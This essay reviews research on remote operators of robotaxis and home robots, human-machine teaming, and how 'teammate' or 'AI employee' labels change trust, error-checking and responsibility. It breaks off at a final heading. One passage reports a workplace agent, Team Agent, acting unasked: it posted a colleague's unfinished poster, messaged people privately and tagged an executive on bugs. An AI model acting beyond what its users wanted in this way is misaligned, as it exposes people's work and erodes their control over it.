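Remote staff who answer requests from a pool avoid the tedium of watching a screen where nothing happens, but they start each case knowing nothing about it. Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early to catch up, but a Waymo agent has only a few seconds. Shifts are also long: Tesla's remote staff typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat, while Aurora's work 12-hour day or night shifts and must leave their desks during breaks.

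Designers also have to decide what the machine will do if the link fails. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, blocks expired commands so that a car doesn't act on an instruction meant for a situation that no longer exists. The companies generally design their vehicles to pull over if they lose contact. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the car can find a safe place without the help it has just lost. Pulling over is also safest when only a few cars do it, because hundreds losing contact together may block the road.

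### Remote workers in the home

Makers of household robots use remote staff for a different reason. Their robots cannot yet do many chores. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In the company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) explain that the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it does not know, which also helps the robot learn. The Robot Report calls this person a teleoperator.

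"Guide" could describe a Waymo agent's brief suggestion, but folding a shirt through a robot's hands takes continuous or nearly continuous control. Demonstrations by the Wall Street Journal and others showed that NEO was slow and often depended on remote operation, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. In February 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) still described NEO as needing help. Notebookcheck pointed out that people may end up doing some of the chores that customers would buy the robot to do.

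Fan-out is therefore close to 1 for any chore that needs a remote operator throughout. The owner still pays for an hour of somebody's work, even if that person is in another city. Remote operation makes commercial sense only if the robot eventually learns from the recordings to do the chore alone.

Those recordings come from inside people's homes. 1X has promised that remote operators will need the owner's approval, that owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter, and that the software can blur people's faces. Blurring faces does not hide a letter on the table or the label on a medicine bottle. It may also remove information the operator needs, such as whether a child is looking at the robot or crying. Keeping the robot out of a room is simpler and probably gives more protection, although the robot then can't clean that room.

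Robotaxi passengers also have less privacy than they might expect. Waymo's agents sometimes look inside a car to check whether it is occupied or clean. Zoox says its staff have no access to riders' personal information, and forbids them to take sensitive information out of the operations centre.

### From "unmanned" to "remotely piloted"

Around 2010, the US Air Force began calling its tele-bots "remotely piloted aircraft" instead of "unmanned aerial vehicles". Shneiderman cites the change as an attempt to clarify responsibility. The word "unmanned" suggested that nobody was responsible for a missile strike, but a pilot in Nevada who fires a missile on another continent is responsible for it.

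The word "unmanned" was also misleading about the work involved. In 2011 the Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. The satellite link could delay the pilot's commands by more than a second, and a plane cannot stop in mid-air while its pilot waits to see their effect. A separate crew near the runway therefore usually handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link.

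The new name did not give the pilot any more control. Some later drones can take off and land automatically, so their pilots have the same title but do less of the flying. The name does give investigators someone to question first, although the pilot acts on orders and often on other people's interpretation of the video.

Robotaxi companies do the opposite. Waymo and Aurora call their software the "Waymo Driver" and the "Aurora Driver", and they call the people in the control room assistants or specialists. This fits their claim that the software is in charge at every moment. But in the school-bus case, the software made the illegal pass after a person had given it the wrong information, and calling the software the "driver" does not settle how to divide the blame among the parts of the company's system.

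## The teammate: a machine that coordinates with people

Requests like those Waymo's cars send to remote agents are central to the idea of a machine teammate. Researchers who take that idea seriously began by studying what people do for one another when they work together.

### What members of a team rely on

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for joint activity. The participants must agree to work towards shared goals. This agreement, which the paper calls the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. The participants must also be able to predict one another's actions and redirect one another when conditions change. Finally, they must maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

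Drivers on a busy road have a compact of this kind. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave as they expect. Maintaining common ground takes continual effort. During an Army exercise the researchers watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he had to call the man to find out.

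The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines and fit roughly under the four headings. The example here is a drone that searches a hillside alongside people on foot.

| Requirement | Challenges for the machine | What the search drone might need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Accept a role and signal when it cannot fill it; negotiate goals; keep the cost of coordinating low | An early warning that its battery won't last to the end of its strip |
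| Mutual predictability | Model what the others are doing; act predictably | The searchers' positions, and a planned path that they can see |
| Redirection | Accept direction; treat every plan as provisional | A way to send it to another gully without restarting the mission |
| Common ground | Show its status and intentions; interpret people's signals; help direct their attention | A marked map of the ground it has covered, and a way to flag the one sighting that matters |

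Some of these requirements conflict. A drone that adapts to its searchers' habits may become harder for them to predict. Horvitz's LookOut could also become less predictable as it learned from its user. Klein and colleagues expected operators to be reluctant to adapt to a system that kept changing in response to them.

It is also hard to decide when a machine should alert its operator. An autopilot that compensates for ice on one wing can hide the problem in the way Bainbridge described, then hand over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late. A good copilot would mention that the plane was getting harder to hold level before handing over control.

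In 2004 the researchers thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into a human compact. They imagined that machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and missing nuances.

### From teamwork to controls

An engineer can't tell from requirements like these what to build. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) therefore reduces most of them to three properties. Observability means team members can see the relevant parts of each other's status, knowledge and surroundings. Predictability means they can rely on each other's actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence each other's behaviour, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. All three are supposed to work both ways between people and machines. The designer aims to provide only as much of each as the team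 needs, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

The method starts with a list of the steps in a task. For each step, the engineers note who could perform it and who could help. Help can be essential, as when a robot cannot open a door, or optional, such as telling a colleague to watch their step. Johnson and colleagues think great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle optional help. The engineers then work out what the helper would need to see, expect and change.

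They illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong built for his 2001 thesis. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, which a person could often judge from a picture. The person therefore had to see the obstacle, count on the robot to ask before proceeding, and be able to affect what it did next. Fong's handheld screen showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

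Johnson's group tested the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and attach a hose to a tap.

The group first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator could not check it during the replay. The engineers then let the operator step through the recording, see each movement in advance, and change, repeat or skip it. A virtual arm on the screen turned green if the real arm could reach the chosen position and red if it could not. In the five hose runs, the operator used the virtual arm for 99 per cent of arm commands. The engineers had also kept the controls for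 individual joints, and without them the robot would have failed three of the five runs.

The group won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The teams used different software and operators, so the scores don't show how much of the lead came from the design method.

The controls closely follow Shneiderman's preview-first rule for supertools. The designers also made use of what computers do best, which he fears designers of teammates will neglect. They gave the operator a three-dimensional model of the scene that could be viewed from any angle, which no human colleague could have supplied. Of the commands the operator sent through the two main views, 87 per cent came from this model and the rest from the robot's own viewpoint.

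### Intentions, reasons and requests

The teammate framing changes what designers put on a screen. A tele-bot's screen mainly shows what is happening around the device. If the search drone chooses some of its own work, the searchers also need to know where it plans to go next, why, and what it needs from them. For example, the screen might show that the drone is leaving the ridge because of the wind and needs someone nearby to look inside a hut.

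The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams that include AI, cites three principles from NASA researchers for coordination between people and machines. People and machine should be able to exchange goals and reasons, the machine should show what it is doing and why, and the operator should be able to change who does which task. These principles conflict with a common ideal that people should barely notice automation.

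Researchers call the second of these principles agent transparency, meaning how far a system shows its aims, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues divided it into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. The first level covers what the agent is doing, the second why, and the third what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

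In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and four colleagues tested the levels on people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three settings. One setting showed basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the last added its predictions and their uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander intended.

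Someone who always accepted the agent's recommendation would have been right in five out of eight missions. Participants made better choices as the agent became more transparent. They also trusted it more and found it more usable, without taking longer or having a measurably higher workload.

This is good evidence for showing reasons when a person has to accept or reject a plan, but weaker evidence for the teammate framing, because a supertool could display the same reasons in its preview. Information also flowed mainly from the agent to the person. When the person had information about the commander's wishes that the agent lacked, they could reject its plan, but a colleague would have listened and proposed a better one.

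### How much a teammate has to be able to do

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass set a demanding standard for teammates. McCarthy lists their six criteria: teammates share a goal, share an understanding of the situation, put the group's needs before their own, see depending on one another as good, know and fill their roles, and trust each other. Groom and Nass argued that people would find robots untrustworthy and reject them because robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self.

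Nass was an unexpected ally for Shneiderman because he was well known for showing that people respond socially to computers. Shneiderman was pleased to quote the verdict of Nass and his co-author that "robots fail as teammates". But plenty of human teams would also fail their test. Two surgeons who dislike depending on each other, for example, can still complete an operation together.

Thomas O'Neill and colleagues required less of a machine teammate in a 2022 review. The person and the machine had to depend on each other's work, and the machine had to have a distinct role and at least partial autonomy. They set the minimum autonomy at level 5 of a ten-level scale like Sheridan and Verplank's, so a drone that only suggested where to search would not qualify.

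This threshold would exclude some machines that researchers already call teammates. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which one participant monitored four "agent teammates" under four arrangements. In the manual arrangement, the agents detected objects but did not help identify them. In the advice arrangement, they suggested what each object was. In the other two, the agents marked the objects themselves, subject to approval or correction. Only these last two arrangements would meet O'Neill's minimum.

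Autonomy alone doesn't make a machine a teammate, since a phone's autocorrect acts at level 7 without coordinating with anyone. Mutual dependence distinguishes a teammate from a tool better than autonomy does, though researchers also disagree about how much of it to require. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration and adds social bonding as a criterion.

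Other researchers take working animals as their model. A search dog responds to its handler, covers ground that people can't, and signals when it finds a scent, even though it doesn't understand the search plan or know why anyone is missing. The National Academies committee chaired by Endsley, whose members included Nancy Cooke, a psychologist at Arizona State University, used this comparison in its reply to Shneiderman. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, soldiers and police worked with both dogs and drones without needing either to search as a person would.

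The committee held that a machine can be a teammate without being a person's equal in ability, responsibility or authority. McCarthy similarly complains that supporters of the tool metaphor fail to distinguish a machine that works in a team with people from a human teammate. The committee wanted people to remain in charge, partly because they are legally and morally responsible and partly because they work better when they are engaged. It acknowledged that the AI of 2022 fell well short of an effective teammate, but considered the criteria useful as a target.

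The comparison with dogs is a good answer to Shneiderman's objection about responsibility. A handler is responsible for what a dog does, so a team can include a member that cannot itself be held responsible. The comparison works less well for what people expect of a teammate. A handler trains with a dog for a long time and would never expect it to understand a briefing. An AI system can discuss the briefing fluently and still miss something a new recruit would know, so the people working with it may not discover its limits until they depend on it.

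### A synthetic pilot joins the crew

Cooke and her colleagues spent years testing how a machine would do as one member of a three-member drone crew. In their simulator, a navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and a photographer then agree on a suitable height and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. They communicate by text, and a late message can spoil the shot.

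The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, report that it had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. With simple programs as its crewmates, it averaged 889 points in 120 test runs, compared with 767 for human pilots in one experiment. The researchers still predicted that it would be better at flying than at teamwork. They expected it to give and request information at the wrong times, provide poor backup, and fail to adjust to different crewmates.

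The researchers first ran an experiment in which every pilot was a person, but in ten of the 20 crews the navigator and photographer believed that the pilot was a machine. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports a preliminary observation that crewmates ignored these supposed machines and sent them terse messages.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) describes the second experiment, in which the synthetic pilot itself flew. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot, ten had an inexperienced human, and ten had an experimenter who was an experienced pilot. The synthetic pilot had outscored people when its crewmates were programs, but with human crewmates its crews scored only about as well overall as those with a novice, and they handled each target less efficiently. The crews with the experienced pilot did better than both other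 groups.

To see why, the researchers examined the rhythm of the messages. They recorded who was sending messages in each short period of a mission and looked for periods with the same pattern. They then calculated

determinism = matches that belong to a longer repeated sequence ÷ all matches.

If 90 of 150 matches belong to repeated sequences, determinism is 60 per cent. At 100 per cent, the crew repeats the same pattern perfectly, and at zero it never repeats itself.

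According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), crews with the synthetic pilot were rigid, while crews of ordinary participants were less stable. Crews with the experienced pilot were in between, with a routine they could depart from, and they performed best. A single pilot could also change how the other two crew members communicated with each other over time.

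Crews in the first experiment were also rigid when they merely believed their pilot was a machine. So the synthetic pilot's limitations can't explain all of the rigidity, and some of it may have come from the way people write to a machine.

In a third experiment, an experimenter played a synthetic pilot with a limited vocabulary while the crews dealt with equipment failures, the pilot's errors and a cyberattack. Moderately flexible coordination again helped crews to recover. Machines have done better in other experiments. Slides from the National Academies cite a 2021 study by McNeese and colleagues in which teams of humans and machines beat all-human ones, but note that results depend heavily on the task's complexity.

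Language models have since solved most of the vocabulary problems, but they do not automatically solve timing. A pilot who writes perfect English can still send the target's altitude after the aircraft has passed the target.

### A teammate in the title

"The Cybernetic Teammate" (2025), the best-known recent experiment on AI teammates, did not test any of these abilities. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, randomly assigning them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better.

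The AI was a chat program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Participants received training and a list of suggested prompts. The program had no role of its own in the project and could not raise a concern unless somebody prompted it. The experiment did not compare it with an AI system designed as a teammate, so the results show how much a chatbot helped people with this kind of task but are not evidence that designing a system as a teammate makes people more productive.

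This mismatch is common. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. Nearly half tested what Hughes and Habli call an assistant, a machine that carries out one person's orders.

### An agent in the office chat

Qadri and colleagues studied a system that came much closer to the definition. Team Agent had its own account at a large technology company and could read a team's chat, documents and bug reports. It could also schedule a meeting, file a bug or send someone a private message without being asked. More than 20 teams used it over five months, producing over 41,000 conversational turns. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

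One of them called Team Agent a "lifesaver". It suggested a meeting when a discussion in the chat dragged on, and in a channel of 1,500 people it got two who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. When a technical lead asked for a good design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier but had been lost in the chat, and the lead approved it. In that last case, though, Team Agent was answering a question, which a good search tool could also have done.

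Most of the failures involved common ground. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it marked differences between successive drafts as errors. Developers found a string of these comments one morning and lost working time to them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because he belonged to the team's chat. When somebody asked how a colleague's poster was going, it posted a link to the unfinished poster. It had permission to open the file but no way to detect that the colleague wasn't ready to show it.

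Team Agent also misread signals between people. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and wrote privately to the joke's author about the tone. When two colleagues were having a useful argument, it offered to arrange a meeting, which left them awkwardly declining something neither had wanted. When it responded to a request for help, other people assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem, so the person who had asked got no help.

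It was also hard to redirect. One user told it to respond less often and it agreed, but the user couldn't see where it had stored the instruction or whether the instruction would last. Johnson and colleagues would want the user to be able to inspect and correct that instruction.

To protect privacy, the developers set a fixed rule that Team Agent couldn't use private conversations when it acted in a group. The rule also kept it from quietly adjusting the plan after hearing a worry in private, as a good project manager does. One engineer remarked that even people sometimes misjudge what they should share.

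Several users thought the agent should have earned its independence gradually, like a new employee. One team did this by giving it low-risk jobs in its own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. But promotion works for people partly because someone good at one task tends to be good at others, and another user pointed out that Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and still get every social norm wrong. Since success at one kind of task was weak evidence of success at another, it would be safer for a team to extend permission one kind of task at a time. Many users already saw the agent as low-ranking and called it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice", which fits the observation in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* that people tend to see AI as a subordinate.

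The interviews can't show how common these problems were, because the researchers chose people for their contrasting opinions. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although separate researchers ran and analysed the interviews. A bigger gap is that no team used a version that acted only on request. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on letting the agent act unasked, which caused most of the trouble.

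### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared two designs of a machine teammate in *Out of sync*. They put an agent called Alex Ivy into the online discussions of 17 student teams, which met weekly to chat for about ten minutes. Forty-eight students took part in the research. The agent's software monitored the chat for triggers, such as a group agreeing too quickly or a member falling silent, and limited the agent to roughly 30 per cent of the turns.

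The researchers randomly gave nine teams a version that challenged ideas with "what if" questions, and eight teams a version that encouraged quiet members and acknowledged neglected contributions. The encouraging version was not allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas.

Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But their ratings of how well their own teams combined ideas and handled disagreements improved, from below the other teams' ratings at the start to above them at the end (p = 0.015). An evaluation after only the first session would have favored the challenging agent on both measures.

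The agent's encouragement may not have caused the improvement. The teams that found their agent least helpful improved most, and the researchers suggest that students may have bonded over putting up with it. The researchers had also changed both versions of the agent after the first session, and they left out one later session because of a technical fault and another because its task was much longer. The ratings measured how students felt about their teamwork, not how well they solved the problems. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show whether the students would have worked together just as well without one.

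## How labels change trust, checking and responsibility

The two versions of Alex Ivy behaved differently, so the students were reacting to more than a word. To isolate the effect of the word "teammate", researchers have to keep the machine or its output the same and change only the role label, the word that introduces a system to its users. A label might affect whether people want to use a system, how carefully they check its work, and whom they blame for its mistakes. It could easily improve one of these and worsen another.

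### A toddler and a travel executive

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which five hired customer-support workers pretended to be a travel chatbot. Participants used the "bot" to choose a hotel and flights for a trip from Montreal. Most of them first read a sentence comparing it to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a "shrewd travel executive" or a trained professional travel assistant. The workers all used the same database and did not know which description a participant had read.

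The 140 participants gave these average ratings out of 5:

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People expected less of the "toddler" and the "teenager" but preferred them after the chat. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast, meaning that users judge a system partly by how far it differs from what they expected. The rating for the "professional" on ease of use also rose during the chat, though much less, so it did not exactly disappoint people.

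A follow-up with five descriptions, and about 20 people for each, suggests that the benefit of modesty is limited. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but very few companies would want to advertise a travel agent as a toddler. The researchers found no significant differences among the other four descriptions, which were middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. A modest label may also please the people who use a bot but attract fewer of them. When another 80 people read the descriptions without using the bot, their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent-sounding versions and 1.5 for the others.

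All of these descriptions were of people, so the experiment did not compare a teammate with a tool.

### "Teammate" against "tool"

Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, directly tested the words "teammate" and "tool". They distinguish the role people believe an AI system has from the role someone announces for it. To study beliefs first, they surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who considered their AI a teammate were more likely to attribute a mind to it, meaning agency (the ability to plan, set goals and act on them) and conscious experience (feelings and sensations). Employees who saw more agency in their AI also found it more useful and easier to use.

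A survey can't show whether the teammate label makes an AI seem more capable or whether people with a capable AI start to think of it as a teammate.

The researchers then ran two experiments in which students read about a newcomer joining their team. In one, with 485 students, the newcomer was either a person or an AI, and was described as either a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the AI's agency 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The label made no difference for human newcomers, presumably because students assumed that a person has a mind.

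The other experiment compared "teammate" with "tool" for an AI newcomer, and its results were clearer. The 505 students attributed more agency and conscious experience to the AI when it was called a teammate. Those who saw more agency also expected the AI to be more useful, so the "teammate" label should have raised the AI's ratings. But among students who attributed equal amounts of mind to the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated it lower than those who had read "tool".

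To separate these effects, the researchers used a path model:

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*.

*a* is how much the label raises perceived agency, *b* is how much the rating rises with each extra point of agency, and *c* is the direct effect, the difference between the labels that agency does not explain. The model also included conscious experience, which the sums below leave out.

| Rating | Through agency (*a* × *b*) | Direct (*c*) | Sum |
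|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

A student might think that a teammate can plan for itself and so will save work, but also worry that it will take somebody's job. Because the first thought raises the rating and the second lowers it, a researcher who compared only the average ratings could miss both effects. In this experiment, two of the three ratings had no significant correlation with the label until the researchers took mind perception into account.

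Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that job insecurity may explain the negative effect, but they did not test this. Ease of interaction fell most, perhaps for the simpler reason that people have to talk to a teammate but can just use a tool.

The direct effect is also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers randomized the label but not how much agency each student perceived. Students who like technology may both see more agency in an AI and expect it to be more useful, which would exaggerate the positive path and make the direct effect look more negative than it is. The negative direct effects did not appear consistently in the other two studies. The students also judged only a short description of an AI they never used.

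The label also increased two kinds of trust indirectly. Students who saw more agency in the AI had more confidence in its reliability, and those who saw more conscious experience in it were more inclined to think that it cared about them. Neither increase necessarily benefits an employer. Calling an AI a teammate doesn't make it more reliable, so trust that comes from the word alone is unwarranted.

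The researchers recommend intermediate labels such as "support" or "assistant", which might make an AI seem capable without suggesting a human mind. This is plausible, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool".

### The same documents with three authors

Someone who trusts a system too much may stop checking its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested this with managers who each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

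The drafts were identical, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of who had written them: the manager using an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. In the latter two accounts, the employee reported to the manager.

Of the 1,261 managers who completed an initial survey, 857 returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813, of whom 713 submitted reviews that could be scored for accuracy. The paper gives January 2025 as the date, but this is probably an error, because the trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), dates from January 2026.

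Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome, but the researchers found effects among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization or workflow charts. In the initial survey, 23 per cent of managers worked for such a company.

| Measure | "AI tool", companies that list AI | Change with "AI employee", same companies | Change with "AI employee", other companies |
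|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Requests for a second reviewer | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

The F1 score combines recall, the share of errors a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

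F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, precision is 0.7 and recall is 0.35. F1 is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.35 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.47. In the companies that list AI, the "AI employee" label lowered F1 by 0.069 from 0.44, or 16 per cent.

The drop did not occur when managers thought Alex was a person. In the same companies, these managers did slightly better than those with the AI tool, though the difference was not significant. The word "employee" therefore can't explain the result by itself. It apparently also matters that the employee is an AI and that the manager's own company treats AI employees as real.

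### Passing the buck, or asking for help

Requests for a second reviewer rose from 50 to about 72 per cent. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, called this "passing the buck" (Rogelberg, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, 2026).

The paper's data also allow a kinder interpretation. Managers reviewed the documents less well with the "AI employee" label, but they were better at asking for help when they needed it. When a second review was free, nearly every manager asked for one, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who asked for help gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The average manager in these companies caught well under half, so asking was often the right choice. Managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance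 about 17 percentage points more often with the "AI employee" label than with the "AI tool" label.

A second reviewer takes up company time and doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the missed errors. If that reviewer also assumes that somebody else is checking, both people may review the document badly.

### How far to trust the subgroup

If companies that list AI made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, they supplied about 190 of the 813 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. That is a small group on which to base a result that the researchers did not find in the full sample. The evidence is strongest for the second reviewer, where the difference in effect between the two kinds of company was significant at the 1 per cent level. It was significant at the 5 per cent level for accuracy and only at the 10 per cent level for responsibility.

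Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to companies. Companies that list AI agents tend to be larger, and their managers in the study were more junior and used AI more often. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. Some other difference between the companies could still explain the pattern.

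The three accounts differed in more than the label. The finance managers with the AI tool read that they had only recently started using it and had drafted the documents themselves with its help. Those with ALEX-3 read that it had written the drafts and had been on their team for six months. A manager might reasonably take more responsibility for a draft they had produced, and check a new system more carefully than one that had been on the team for six months. A cleaner test would change only whether ALEX-3 is called "an AI tool" or "an AI employee".

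Only about three quarters of the managers in the "AI tool" group later identified the author correctly, so the measured effects may be smaller than they would have been if everyone had noticed the label.

### Why the press figures differ

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the research team, reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors in a study of "more than 1,200 managers". That many people took the survey, but far fewer took part in the comparison that produced the effect. The summary doesn't mention that the effect was confined to companies with AI on their organization charts, although its responsibility figures, 9 and 8 points, match those for that group.

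The 18 per cent may come from a different measure. The paper's 16 per cent refers to F1, while the share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37 per cent, a relative drop of about 19 per cent. BCG does not show its calculation, so this is a guess.

Rogelberg also leaves out the restriction to certain companies. She adds that people in the "AI employee" group worried more about AI replacing them and had less trust in how their employer would use it. A short summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues similarly reports a loss of trust and professional identity as a finding of the randomized experiment. In the March 2026 paper, however, the label had no significant effect on job insecurity. The worry and distrust are correlations from its initial survey, among managers whose leaders already described AI as a teammate or employee. Those leaders may have been planning to replace staff, which would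 worry managers whatever the leaders called AI.

Some accounts, such as The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), compare the AI employee with a human author instead of a tool. This comparison helps show whether managers treat ALEX-3, the AI employee, like Alex, the human, but a company deciding whether to call its software a tool or an employee needs the comparison with the tool.

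Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports the 16 per cent figure and says that it applies only to certain companies. He calls this a reduction in "monitoring intensity", although F1 measures what managers found, not how hard they looked. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a July version of the paper, also gives about 16 per cent for the same group of companies.

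### The words users choose

Companies can choose a label for a product, but they can't make people think of it that way. Bullock, Landay and Bernstein (2026), in *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design*, compared how the companies behind ChatGPT, Twitter and YouTube had described these services with how users described them. They searched archived copies of each service's home and "about" pages, from its launch until 2024, for statements that the service "is" something. They report 21 company metaphors, although their counts for the three services add up to 20. They then collected 554 valid metaphors by asking about 300 users to complete sentences such as "ChatGPT is a … because …". More than 900 other users rated how well a selection of these matched their own experience.

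Only half of the 16 key words in the companies' metaphors appeared in any user's metaphor. Twitter had called itself a "window to the world", but the metaphor its users rated highest was a "chaotic town square".

"Assistant" was the main exception. OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as a "superassistant for every member of your team", and seven of the users' metaphors also contained the word "assistant", all of them in the top quarter of the ratings for ChatGPT. The highest-rated metaphor overall, however, called ChatGPT a tool "because you can use it for work" and averaged 4.36 out of 5. An encyclopedia, a toolbox and a library came next.

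This is good evidence that company and user metaphors often differ, but weaker evidence that users reject the company's label, because many of them had probably never read an "about" page. Almost anyone who uses ChatGPT at work could agree with the reason given for calling it a tool, so the tool metaphor's high rating may partly reflect agreement with that reason rather than with the metaphor. The researchers collected the metaphors in August and September 2024, when most people knew ChatGPT as something that answered questions. People who now give it a task and come back an hour later might choose other metaphors.

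Users also disagreed with one another. On average, Black users gave a rating of 3.92 to the idea that ChatGPT is a compass guiding people through information, while white users gave it 2.43. A single label is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. The writers who talked about "prompting" Autowrite, despite its menus and sliders, were also using their own metaphor.

These differences matter for the label experiments because a manager who reads "AI employee" may still think of a spreadsheet. Managers at companies that list AI may have been more willing to accept the description.

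### Only people can be responsible

Shneiderman's first objection to "teammate" was that computers bear no legal or moral responsibility. Rogelberg quotes Kropp making the same argument about AI employees. Kropp says nobody can hire or fire software, so a person has to be responsible for the process.

The experiment suggests that this argument matters in practice. If managers assign an extra 8 per cent of the responsibility to the AI, nobody can hold the AI to account for that share. A company can retrain the software or switch it off, but the software can't pay compensation or lose its job. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between perceived and enforceable responsibility an "accountability wedge". One manager they interviewed said that nobody would penalize the AI for a mistake, but "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to Krass, people at another manager's company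 asked why Kevin, an AI agent, had made a mistake.

Working with an AI does not always make people feel less responsible, though. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) includes a study of 302 people on discrimination in bank loan processing. Those paired with an AI took 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility, compared with 40.8 for those paired with a person. The researchers tested whether this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague.

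If that is the reason, the two results are consistent. People may keep more responsibility when their partner is an AI than when it is a person, but give some of it up when a label makes the AI sound more independent. The "teammate" label increased perceived agency in the experiment with 505 students, but no single study has yet tested whether a label changes perceived agency and, as a result, responsibility.

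### The moral crumple zone

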